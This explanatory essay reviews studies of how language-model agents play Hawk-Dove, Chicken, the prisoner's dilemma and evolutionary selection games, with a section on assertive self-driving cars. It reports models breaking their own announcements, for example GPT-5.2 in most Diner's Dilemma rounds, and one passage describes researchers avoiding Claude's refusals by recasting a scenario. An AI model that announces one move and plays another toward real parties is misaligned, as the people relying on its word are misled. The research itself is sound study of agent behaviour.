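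Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama treating other agents' announcements as binding and adjusting its behavior to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as just talk. A lone Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. But the explanation may be incomplete. In all-Llama groups, agents typically announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they had often seen that announcements weren't binding. And when two Llamas joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llamas came out 2.85 ahead.

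In El Farol, by contrast, Llamas playing among themselves almost always stayed home and earned nothing, although they usually announced that they would go. A lone Claude among them could therefore go to an empty bar, and it averaged 7.40. The Llamas lost nothing, since they weren't using the bar anyway. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents crowded the bar so often that they averaged −0.88, so a lone Llama among them did better than they did. GPT-5.2 and Llama could each invade the other, as Hawk-Dove predicts for a strategy that presses and one that yields.

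Payoffs in El Farol are −5, 0 or 10, so with 20 trials per combination the smaller differences could be chance. But a lone Claude's lead over the Llamas around it is too large for that, at 7.36, or 8.51 when Claude announced last. Those figures come from the detailed results of Shi and colleagues, and they don't match the paper's description of the gaps in this game as minimal, at less than 0.40.

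The study also gives a reason not to label any of these models a general exploiter. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma but 15.3% of the time in a game that rewards joint effort, where Claude never broke one. A buyer that judged which agents keep their word from one kind of game could be badly wrong about how they behave in another.

### Cars that always yield

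Road traffic offers a case outside the laboratory. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze how pedestrians and self-driving cars would behave at crosswalks. Millard-Ball's post about the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the crosswalk as a game of chicken that pedestrians usually lose today. They yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car that reliably stops removes that risk, so pedestrians can step out "with impunity" as long as the car has enough distance to brake.

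Millard-Ball expected this to slow self-driving cars in cities. According to a UC Santa Cruz summary, the disadvantage might also discourage people from adopting them. He also thought cities might respond by either fencing off sidewalks and enforcing jaywalking laws or giving streets over to pedestrians.

This prediction depends on whether pedestrians can recognize self-driving cars. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that pedestrians may not be able to tell which cars are self-driving, and may therefore wait. Careless human drivers then protect the cautious cars, much as hidden retaliators protect doves. Suppose crossing immediately is worth 1 to a pedestrian and the expected harm from stepping in front of a human driver is 5. If all cars look alike, pedestrians will wait until fewer than one car in five has a human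 driver. If they can recognize self-driving cars, they can step in front of them as soon as the cars are introduced.

In 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, made its cars more assertive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying that the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive" and that it needed this to expand in San Francisco. One pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was past the front of it. electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) lists other reported changes, including hesitating for less time, overtaking faster and rolling through stop signs.

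This shows that a developer may abandon a yielding default when it causes problems, and that it can change a whole fleet through software updates. It is weaker evidence that anyone was exploiting the cars. Ludwick said that passive cars disrupt traffic, which could happen if they just hesitated too long at junctions. None of these reports measures whether pedestrians or other drivers had learned to push in front of Waymos, or whether they stopped doing so after the change.

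Waymo's more assertive cars are not hawks, because a hawk accepts a collision if the other side doesn't give way, and these cars presumably still brake for a person who stays in the road. A pedestrian who realizes this can keep stepping out, so the new style may deter only people who mistake it for a willingness to collide. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, Waymo says that assertiveness also makes its cars more predictable. That is plausible, since a car that takes its turn is easier to anticipate than one that keeps hesitating.

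## How do models from different developers behave by default?

Waymo deliberately made its cars more assertive and told a newspaper about the change. When a business upgrades the language model behind its agent, the new version may press harder or yield sooner than the old one, and the business may not be told. Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* has broad data on such differences, but little of it comes from Chicken. Mammadli and colleagues have better data on Chicken, but only for ten openly downloadable models.

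### Cooperation in 25 models

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheap ones, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents such as tit for tat, with five trials of every pairing in every game. The other nine, which were more powerful, played only scripted opponents, with one trial each. The prompts explained the payoffs in words, labeled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F, and gave the number of rounds. Affonso added no system prompt, so the results show how the models behave by default in a bare game.

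Average cooperation rates over ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemma experiments. One of the paper's figures labels the models' averages as prisoner's dilemma rates too, but only four of the ten games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Three are public goods games, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot, and the others are the Diner's Dilemma, El Farol and a commons game. In the commons game, each player takes up to 50 units from a pool, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. El Farol and the commons game resemble Hawk-Dove, but Affonso's tables don't include separate rates for either.

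This is how often some of the models cooperated overall, and how they responded to their partner's last move:

| Model | Developer | Overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
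| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Alibaba | 49.4% | 70.7% | 7.4% |
| Ministral 14B | Mistral | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso sorts the models into types by how they respond to their partner's moves. Claude Opus 4.6 is a "strict reciprocator" and plays much like tit for tat. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are "unconditional defectors", which seldom cooperate whatever their partner does. Llama 3.3 70B is the only "anti-reciprocator": it cooperates more often after its partner defects, so an opponent could learn to exploit it by defecting.

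The data don't establish that the Gemini 3 models hold grudges, although they are "grudge-holders" in this scheme because they almost never cooperate right after a defection. Tit for tat never does either. Detecting a grudge requires knowing whether the model starts cooperating again once its partner does, and the published rates don't separate those rounds from rounds that follow unbroken cooperation.

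None of the 25 models is a dove in these games. Even the most forgiving, Ministral 14B, cooperated after fewer than a quarter of its partner's defections. But since most of the games aren't Hawk-Dove, we can't tell from these figures which models would back down from a hawk.

Most of the sixteen cheaper models cooperated at least as often with their own copies as with other models. The prompt described the opponent only as another player, but the models didn't need to recognize their copies to do this. Two models that start by cooperating and then reciprocate will keep cooperating.

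### Defection in the last round

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, nobody can punish a defection in round ten. A player who reasons backward from there should defect throughout, but people often cooperate for most of the game, and 10% to 20% still do so at the end. The models differed sharply in the last round:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
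| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The opponents probably cause much of the decline in cooperation before round ten, since some are scripted to defect from the start and a reciprocator soon stops cooperating with them. But between rounds nine and ten, Gemini 3 Pro went from cooperating about half the time to never cooperating, while Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change. In the explanations they wrote with their moves, the Gemini 3 models mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then used words such as "defect".

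Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, because their explanations refer to fairness even in the last round. Affonso acknowledges that the models may instead not be reasoning backward from the end of the game. The larger Claude models also don't all behave alike, since Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate nearly halved in the last round.

Pressing in the last round of Hawk-Dove is riskier than defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose V is 2, C is 10, and two agents share the prize for nine rounds and then both press. Each earns 9 from sharing and loses 4 on average in the clash, which leaves it with 5 instead of the 10 it would have earned by sharing in every round. Pressing in the last round has a higher expected payoff than sharing only if the chance that the other agent also presses is below V/C, or 20% here. A model that reasons carefully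 about the last round of a prisoner's dilemma might therefore hold back in Hawk-Dove, while one that has only learned to defect at the end would still press.

This behavior should be rarer among real agents, which often don't know which meeting will be their last. It matters most when the end is obvious, as in the final month of a contract. Affonso's powerful models never played each other, so the data don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would turn on Claude Opus 4.6 in round ten.

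### Changes from one version to the next

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models. It dropped from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, and from 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. All of these models played under the same conditions, so different opponents can't explain much of the change.

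The more powerful models don't fit either trend, and extrapolating from the small models would have predicted the wrong direction for both companies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, compared with 23.0% for GPT-5.3 and 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time, but its successor, 3.1 Pro, only 35.7%. Each rate is based on 56 to 90 games and has a margin of error of 6 to 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that GPT-5.4 was more cooperative than GPT-5.3, but the difference between the two Gemini models is less certain.

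In Affonso's published averages, upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raises defection from about 50% to 94% of moves, slightly less than double. That is a large change for a business that expects its purchasing agent to behave as before. Affonso warns that the upgraded model "defects 33 times more frequently", but that figure is wrong because it compares the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model.

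Affonso also finds that cooperation rates differ by about 30 percentage points between the two small Claude Haiku models and the four larger Claude models, and suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But the larger models' partners also cooperated more. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of rounds, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku 4.5 had responded in its usual way to partners as cooperative as Opus's, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, closing almost half of its gap with Opus. This adjustment may overstate the partners' effect, because a reciprocating partner cooperates more with a more cooperative model.

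### How models play Chicken

Affonso reports that 20 of the 25 models had a risk-taking index below 0.09. The supplement defines risk-taking as the share of rounds in which a model chose the risky move in Chicken, so most models apparently swerved more than 91% of the time. However, the risk category also includes two signaling games. If the index averaged those in as zeros, models could have chosen the risky move up to twice as often as the index suggests. The supplement describes its two versions of Chicken in words but gives no payoffs or separate results for each model.

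A model that swerves this often isn't necessarily a dove, because the payoffs can make frequent swerving the equilibrium strategy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models in a version of Chicken whose mixed equilibrium is to swerve 90% of the time, and the models mostly did so. Affonso doesn't give payoffs, so we can't tell whether the 20 models swerved more often than the equilibrium for their game or about as often.

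The models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* became more dovish when the researchers gave them a score for how similar they were to the other player. Whatever the score, they swerved more often, usually every time, so a hawk could benefit from a platform that displayed such scores. The paper also gives a reason for going straight, which is that a player completely different from its opponent can do so without risking that the opponent does the same. This reasoning leads agents that can identify their own copies to become more aggressive toward everyone else.

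Mammadli and colleagues report Chicken results for each of ten models from four families: IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and several from Mistral. Each pair played 300 separate one-round games, so no model could react to its opponent's earlier moves. The scores below run from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible). The table also includes Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and higher total output lowers the price.

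| Model | Chicken | Cournot duopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 87.3 | 13.2 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 86.4 | 18.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 84.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.7 | 42.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 82.2 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 40.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.0 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9 | 48.9 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 69.6 | 7.8 |

Granite 8B (8 billion parameters) dared in 96% of rounds and had the lowest Chicken score. The 3B and 30B versions never dared and had the two highest scores. A business that moved from the 3B version to the 8B would therefore replace a dove with a hawk, and moving on to the 30B would give it a dove again.

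If models spread in proportion to these scores, the two yielding Granites would become more common at first, because they score above the average of 80. This suggests that the group had more than the stable share of hawks. How far that share would fall depends on V and C. Mammadli and colleagues used the default payoffs of the OutplayArena platform and don't report them, so we can't compare the models' behavior with V/C. The scores also depend on the opponents. If every other agent always swerved, Granite 4.1 8B would score highest.

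### One scale or several

Affonso argues that cooperation and bargaining are separate traits, so models don't all fit on one scale from dove to hawk. In negotiation games between models, average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, regardless of how cooperative the models were elsewhere. However, only the sixteen cheaper models negotiated with each other, and none of them cooperated more than 57% of the time, so the comparison leaves out the Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% in Nash demand games while OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which hints at some connection between the two traits.

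None of these averages looks hawkish. If one model claims 32 of 100 tokens and another claims 41, the deal succeeds but 27 tokens go unclaimed.

Trust games give a clearer reason to doubt that models can be ranked on a single scale of cooperativeness. In these games, one player sends money, which triples in value, and hopes the other player will return some of it. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9% of the time, but its trust index was 0.59, slightly above the average of 0.57 for Anthropic's models.

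A model's low cooperation rate is also a poor predictor of how it plays Chicken. Eight of Affonso's models cooperated less than 30% of the time, but at most five of the 25 had a risk-taking index of 0.09 or more, so at least three of those eight took few risks. Similarly, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models on GT-HarmBench, a set of 2,009 high-stakes scenarios, and found that models that often defected in prisoner's dilemmas tended to hold back in Chicken, apparently because the payoffs for a collision were catastrophic. These models still showed some tendency to defect in Chicken.

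Mammadli and colleagues looked for common dimensions behind seven measures of behavior, including daring in Chicken and aggressiveness in Cournot duopoly. The largest dimension, which they interpret as competitiveness, accounts for 43% of the differences between their ten models. Daring and aggressive production both increase with it, which gives some support to the idea of a general hawkishness. But with so few models, chance alone would produce a fairly large main dimension, and the one they found leaves more than half of the differences unexplained.

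Even a consistently aggressive model wouldn't do well in every game. Llama 3.3 70B had the best score in Cournot duopoly, where the Llama models competed aggressively, but nearly the worst in Chicken. A firm that chose its agent based on the Cournot results could get one that does badly in contests where both sides lose heavily if neither yields.

### Learning which model to field

Mammadli and colleagues built selectors that choose which model to play each round. The most successful uses Thompson sampling. It keeps an estimate of how well each model has done so far, draws a random value from the range around each estimate, and plays the model with the highest draw. It occasionally tries models whose performance is still uncertain but increasingly favors those that have done well. Each selector played 300 rounds against each of the ten models, with the opponent's identity hidden.

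In Chicken, there was little to gain from learning about the opponent. Granite 4.1 3B, which always swerves, had an average payoff score of 86.7 on its own. The Thompson sampler scored 87.4, and RouterDC, a selector trained on earlier games, scored 87.8. A selector that knew its opponent's identity and had the results of earlier matches scored 88.9. When the researchers instead had Llama 3.3 70B read the history and choose a model each round, the score was only 80.6.

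The selectors' target combined high payoffs with low running cost, which counted for half. On this measure, the Thompson sampler scored 85.1, well below the 91.9 of Mistral Nemo 12B, which is very cheap to run. The sampler probably scored lower because it tried out expensive models.

Testing selectors that adapt to each other comes closer to the evolutionary question, because each one's best choice then depends on what the others have learned. Mammadli and colleagues ran this test only in Cournot duopoly, where the Thompson sampler again came first, with 72.4 on the combined measure. Two versions that discounted old results to follow a changing opponent scored 65.9 and 63.1. Cournot duopoly partly resembles Hawk-Dove, because the more one firm produces, the less its rival gains by producing more. Whether competing selectors would settle near V/C in Chicken remains untested.

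### Is the developer the right unit?

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. The published averages for the 25 models support this only modestly. Differences between developers account for about 40% of the variance in cooperation, and differences between models from the same developer account for the rest. Random groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average. Whether a model was one of the nine powerful ones accounts for 36% by itself, and those nine also faced different opponents. Four of the nine came from Anthropic, which may make that company look more distinctive than it is.

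The wording of the models' explanations shows a similar pattern. Affonso found that Claude models explained their moves in similar terms, whatever their size or version. Explanations from OpenAI's models resembled each other less than they resembled those from some rival models. When Anthropic's models were excluded, explanations from two models by the same developer were no more alike than those from two models by different developers. Knowing an agent's developer may therefore help an opponent predict its behavior if the developer is Anthropic, but helps very little if it is OpenAI.

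Meta's models also behaved differently across studies. Llama 3.3 70B seldom cooperated in Affonso's games, but Llama 4 Maverick let rivals exploit it in the mixed groups that Shi and colleagues tested. The games and instructions differed, so the contrast may not be entirely due to the models. Still, two buyers who had each seen only one of these studies would form opposite views of Meta's models.

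The exact model version and its instructions are a better basis for predicting a clash than the developer. Affonso planned tests with cover stories, goals and personalities but didn't run them at scale, so the published rates describe models without the kind of prompt a business would write. The evidence on Chicken is especially thin. A powerful model's record could rest on as few as eight matches, one against each of four scripted opponents in each of two versions of the game. Mammadli and colleagues found that a smaller sample needed 200 runs per pairing to reproduce at least 95% of their final pairwise rankings in every game. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since Affonso's tests, and the earlier reversals make the behavior of those models hard to predict.

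Counting each model version separately, rather than grouping them by developer, also lowers the share of encounters in which an agent meets its own copy. If a developer has 60% of the market and its customers are evenly split among three versions, an agent meets its own version in only 20% of its encounters. The developer can still reduce clashes among all three because it sets their defaults. To do that, it has to test the versions against each other in a game where both sides can lose if both press, rather than only measure how often each one cooperates.

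## What happens when selection acts on populations of language-model agents?

Testing model versions against each other shows which ones clash, but not which ones would spread if businesses kept copying the agents that earned the most. Researchers have begun to simulate that kind of selection, mostly in populations that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can survive in that game because agents can punish a defector in later rounds.

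### The Moran process

The replicator equation describes a population so large that luck averages out. The Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958, describes a small population that changes one agent at a time:

1. Every agent plays every other agent, and its total payoff is its fitness.
2. The simulation picks one agent to copy. An agent with twice the fitness of another has twice the chance.
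3. The copy replaces an agent picked at random, regardless of fitness.
4. These steps repeat until every agent is of the same type.

Suppose that 8 of 12 agents are aggressive and score 1 each, while the other 4 score 1.5 each. The chance that the next copy is aggressive is 8/(8 + 6), or 57%. That is less than the aggressors' 67% share of the population, so their number tends to fall. The worse strategy can still take over by luck, especially in a population this small. If every type scored the same, a type's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so eight aggressors among 12 agents should take over in 67% of runs.

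### Strategies from a single model

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, applied this process to strategies that language models wrote. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe whole strategies in plain English, because earlier work had found that models play badly when they choose one move at a time. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, another disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third had the model criticize and rewrite its first attempt. GPT-4o then turned every strategy into a program.

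Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario in which academic researchers could hide findings from a colleague. Willis and colleagues avoided these refusals by moving the scenario to commercial engineering.

Each population had 12 agents. An agent's type was its attitude, and before every 1,000-round match it drew one of the 25 strategies for that attitude. Some populations started with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude. In half of the conditions, every move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

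All 12 agents in each population used strategies from the same model, so a run can show whether Claude's aggressive strategies beat Claude's cooperative ones, but not what would happen if Claude's agents met GPT-4o's.

When the strategies started in equal numbers and there were no errors, aggressors won 4% to 19% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The cooperative and neutral strategies usually opened by cooperating and then roughly followed tit for tat, so they were closer to retaliators than to doves.

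The starting mix of agents made a large difference to which kind won. With the direct prompt, two of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 points a round against each other, and two aggressive ones averaged 1.81. When the two kinds met, the aggressor averaged 2.09 and the cooperator 1.55. Counting the neutral agents, these payoffs give a cooperator 2.47 and an aggressor 2.08 when 4 of the 12 agents are aggressive. When 8 are aggressive, both average 1.94, and with more than 8 the aggressors do better. The simulations fit this closely. Aggressors won 14% of runs that started with 4 of them and 66% of runs that started with 8.

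### Newer models

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the design with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. In August, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, did the same with models from four Chinese laboratories. This is how often aggressive agents took over, as a range across the three prompts:

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, 10% errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, 10% errors |
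|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Luck alone* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |
| GPT-4o | 13–19% | 16–28% | 35–66% | 59–63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16% | 15–37% | 36–50% | 41–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9–16% | 38–42% | 37–48% | 72–75% |
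| Qwen3-Max | 1–14% | 29–44% | 19–43% | 58–77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2–18% | 25–31% | 17–57% | 55–63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8–23% | 35–41% | 45–70% | 66–80% |

Without errors, aggressors generally did worse than chance. The one exception, GLM-5.1's 70% when starting from an aggressive majority, is within the margin of error. In the hardest condition, the four models in the May study ended with aggressors in 52% to 77% of runs. The paper reports that two of its 12 combinations of model and prompt exceeded 67%, but its table shows three, at 70%, 73% and 77%. Only the last two are clearly above chance.

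The prompt often mattered as much as the model. In runs without errors that started with an aggressive majority, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies won 12% of the time with the direct prompt and 59% after the model had criticized and rewritten its strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that such rewriting can make aggressive populations more likely. However, the rewritten aggressive strategies were also much less aggressive toward each other, so a population of them is far better off than one might expect from the label. Two of them playing each other averaged 2.43 points a round, compared with 1.00 for two of the originals and 3 for full cooperation.

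Aggressors can also win often because the cooperators they face are weak. When the prompt disguised the game, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressors won 65% of the runs they started in the majority. Its cooperative strategies averaged 0.99 against those aggressors, which averaged 1.80. The same aggressors might have done much worse against another developer's cooperators.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes from the August study that a model's laboratory matters more than its country. With the direct prompt, an equal start and no errors, aggressors won 9% of runs for DeepSeek and 8% for GLM, but only 2% for Kimi and 1% for Qwen. The average was 5%, the same as for the four Western models in the May study. With the same prompt but with errors, Qwen's aggressors won 44% of runs from an equal start and 77% from a majority, among the highest figures in the table.

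Cooperative and neutral agents played almost identically, so which of the two won more often means little. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model translate about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies into code, the number of combinations in which cooperators won most often rose from six to nine out of 12. But the aggressors' share with the direct prompt changed by at most four percentage points.

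### How errors help aggressors

Reciprocity works by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, and errors blur the difference. To see how much, suppose that all aggressors always defect and all cooperators play tit for tat. These are the average points per round in a long match:

| Who meets | No errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat against tit for tat | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Tit for tat against a defector | 1.00 | 1.20 |
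| Defector against tit for tat | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Defector against defector | 1.00 | 1.29 |

After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating. A second error can restore cooperation or leave both defecting. Over a long match, they spend equal time in each of the four combinations of moves, so each player averages 2.25 points per round. Defectors gain because tit for tat sometimes cooperates with them, either by mistake or in reply to their own accidental cooperation.

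With eight defectors and four tit-for-tat players, each tit-for-tat player scores 55% more than a defector if there are no errors, but only 6% more if there are. In the Moran process, errors therefore raise the defectors' chance of taking over from 20% to 54%, or from 1% to 17% if they start with four agents. When scores are this close, the starting shares largely decide the outcome, which is why most results in the last column of the table for the ten models lie near the starting share of 67%. An aggressive population that wins 60% of those runs does so because it started with more agents, not because aggression gave it an advantage.

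The payoffs of Qwen3-Max's strategies for the direct prompt almost exactly matched the error-free payoffs in this example, and its aggressors won 1% of runs from an equal start and 19% from a majority. The model wrote a separate set of strategies for games with errors. In those games, its aggressors won far more often than they would have against tit for tat, so its cooperative strategies apparently handled errors badly.

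Willis and colleagues suggest that errors help aggressors by masking their intentions. If a defection might be an accident, the other side has less reason to retaliate. This may well happen, but tit for tat responds only to the other side's last move, whatever the intention behind it, so errors can help aggressors even without masking their intentions.

### Different developers' models in one population

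*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* includes a tournament in which models from three developers competed directly. It began with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, a "Bayesian" program that estimates its opponent's strategy, and a program that moves at random. The models chose every move themselves, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after any round.

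The researchers used a formula for selection rather than a Moran process. After each phase, they divided each type's average score per move by the average across all types, squared that ratio, and multiplied the type's population by it. They then rounded the populations and adjusted them to keep the total at 20.

| Phase | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini | Bayesian | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
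| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The random program clearly did worst. The three language models cooperated in 93% to 96% of their moves, and their numbers stopped changing once the random program was gone. The models may have been competing mainly over which of them did best against that program.

GPT-4o Mini's drop from five copies to three may be due more to rounding than to poor play. If the four surviving types had scored about equally well in phase 3, their copies would have come to 5, 6, 6 and 6, three too many. The rules remove any surplus from the lowest-scoring type, however small the gap, which would leave GPT-4o Mini with three. The tournament also ran only once.

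Claude was the most forgiving of the three models and still finished with more copies than it started with. After an opponent exploited it, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o Mini and 9% for Gemini.

The outcome was very different when matches were short. In another tournament, Gemini and GPT-4o Mini began with two copies each in a population of 24 that also included ten classical strategies, and every round had a 75% chance of being the last. Gemini defected in 98% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 4, 8 and then 17, before falling to 16. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and had died out by the third phase. Besides Gemini, the only survivor was a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting.

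Match length matters because cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns more than defecting only if matches last more than two rounds on average. Over an average of m rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 3m each, while a defector facing tit for tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, or m + 4 in total. With a 75% chance of stopping after each round, m is about 1.3. With a 25% chance, it is 4, and in that tournament no type's numbers changed. With a 10% chance, GPT-4o Mini grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. The ranking of these two models reversed depending on the expected length of a match.

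### Do the agents adapt?

Selection matters less if agents adjust their own behavior when conditions change. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using one model from each of five developers. In the game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund ends below the target of 120 units, there is a probability p that all players lose their remaining units. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

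When p is below one half, the group does best by contributing nothing. At a 10% risk, each player would expect to keep 36 units by doing so, compared with 20 after contributing an equal share. Yet four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when there was no risk. The prompt never stated the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 7.7 units at a 10% risk and 20.1 at a 90% risk, while the other models still responded little to the size of the risk. An operator who states the goal may therefore get an agent that adapts better, but only with some models.

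Most of the models responded more to their partners than to the risk. When playing with five copies of Grok 4.20, which contributes heavily, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contribution to 10.5 units. But in 1,000 games against scripted partners, the models made the optimal choice only 186 times, and in all of those games that choice happened to be an equal share.

As in Hawk-Dove, a player in this game gains by holding back if others will cover the gap, but if everyone holds back, all of them risk losing everything. Unlike in Hawk-Dove, a single player can ruin the outcome for the whole group. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always met the target, but groups with five Geminis and one Qwen met it in only 11 of 30 games.

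Huynh and colleagues then calculated which model would spread if agents tended to copy others that earned more. Unlike the Moran studies of single models, their calculation used payoffs from groups that mixed two developers' models. In a population of six agents, all in one group, Qwen did best. Everyone in a group faces the same risk, so whoever contributes less always earns more than the others. At a 90% risk, the populations this selection produced met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random.

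With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk, because an agent that causes its own group to fail falls behind agents in other groups. The winner changed at a population of only seven or eight agents, so a market with a handful of competing agents could favor behavior that would be a disadvantage in a slightly larger one. The result is somewhat fragile, since the winner also changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues left out one of the models.

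Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, changed the stakes more simply, by multiplying every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change the best reply to any move, so in theory it shouldn't change how anyone plays. But all five models' cooperation rates changed with the scale. Grok 4.20's ranged from 27% to 91%, GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37% to 45%. The largest changes came at very small payoffs, and the models didn't all move in the same direction.

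Each model played only against itself, and the prompt described payoffs as penalties in a criminal interrogation. Some models may have misunderstood the game, since Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. A cooperation rate measured with payoffs of 3 and 5 also may not hold when the same agent negotiates over thousands of dollars.

The scale of payoffs can also affect selection. Multiplying all payoffs by ten makes no difference in the Moran process that Willis and colleagues used, because an agent's chance of being copied depends on its share of the total. Under the imitation rule that Han and colleagues used, larger payoffs make agents copy the better strategy more reliably. In their calculations, constant defection became more common as payoffs grew.

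### Why the results conflict

Zúñiga Bolívar reports in the May study that the Willis group later extended its framework to hundreds of agents under cultural evolution and found that newer models made outcomes worse for the population. This seems to conflict with the result that cooperative strategies from newer models usually beat aggressive ones. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that population size or the way selection works might explain the difference.

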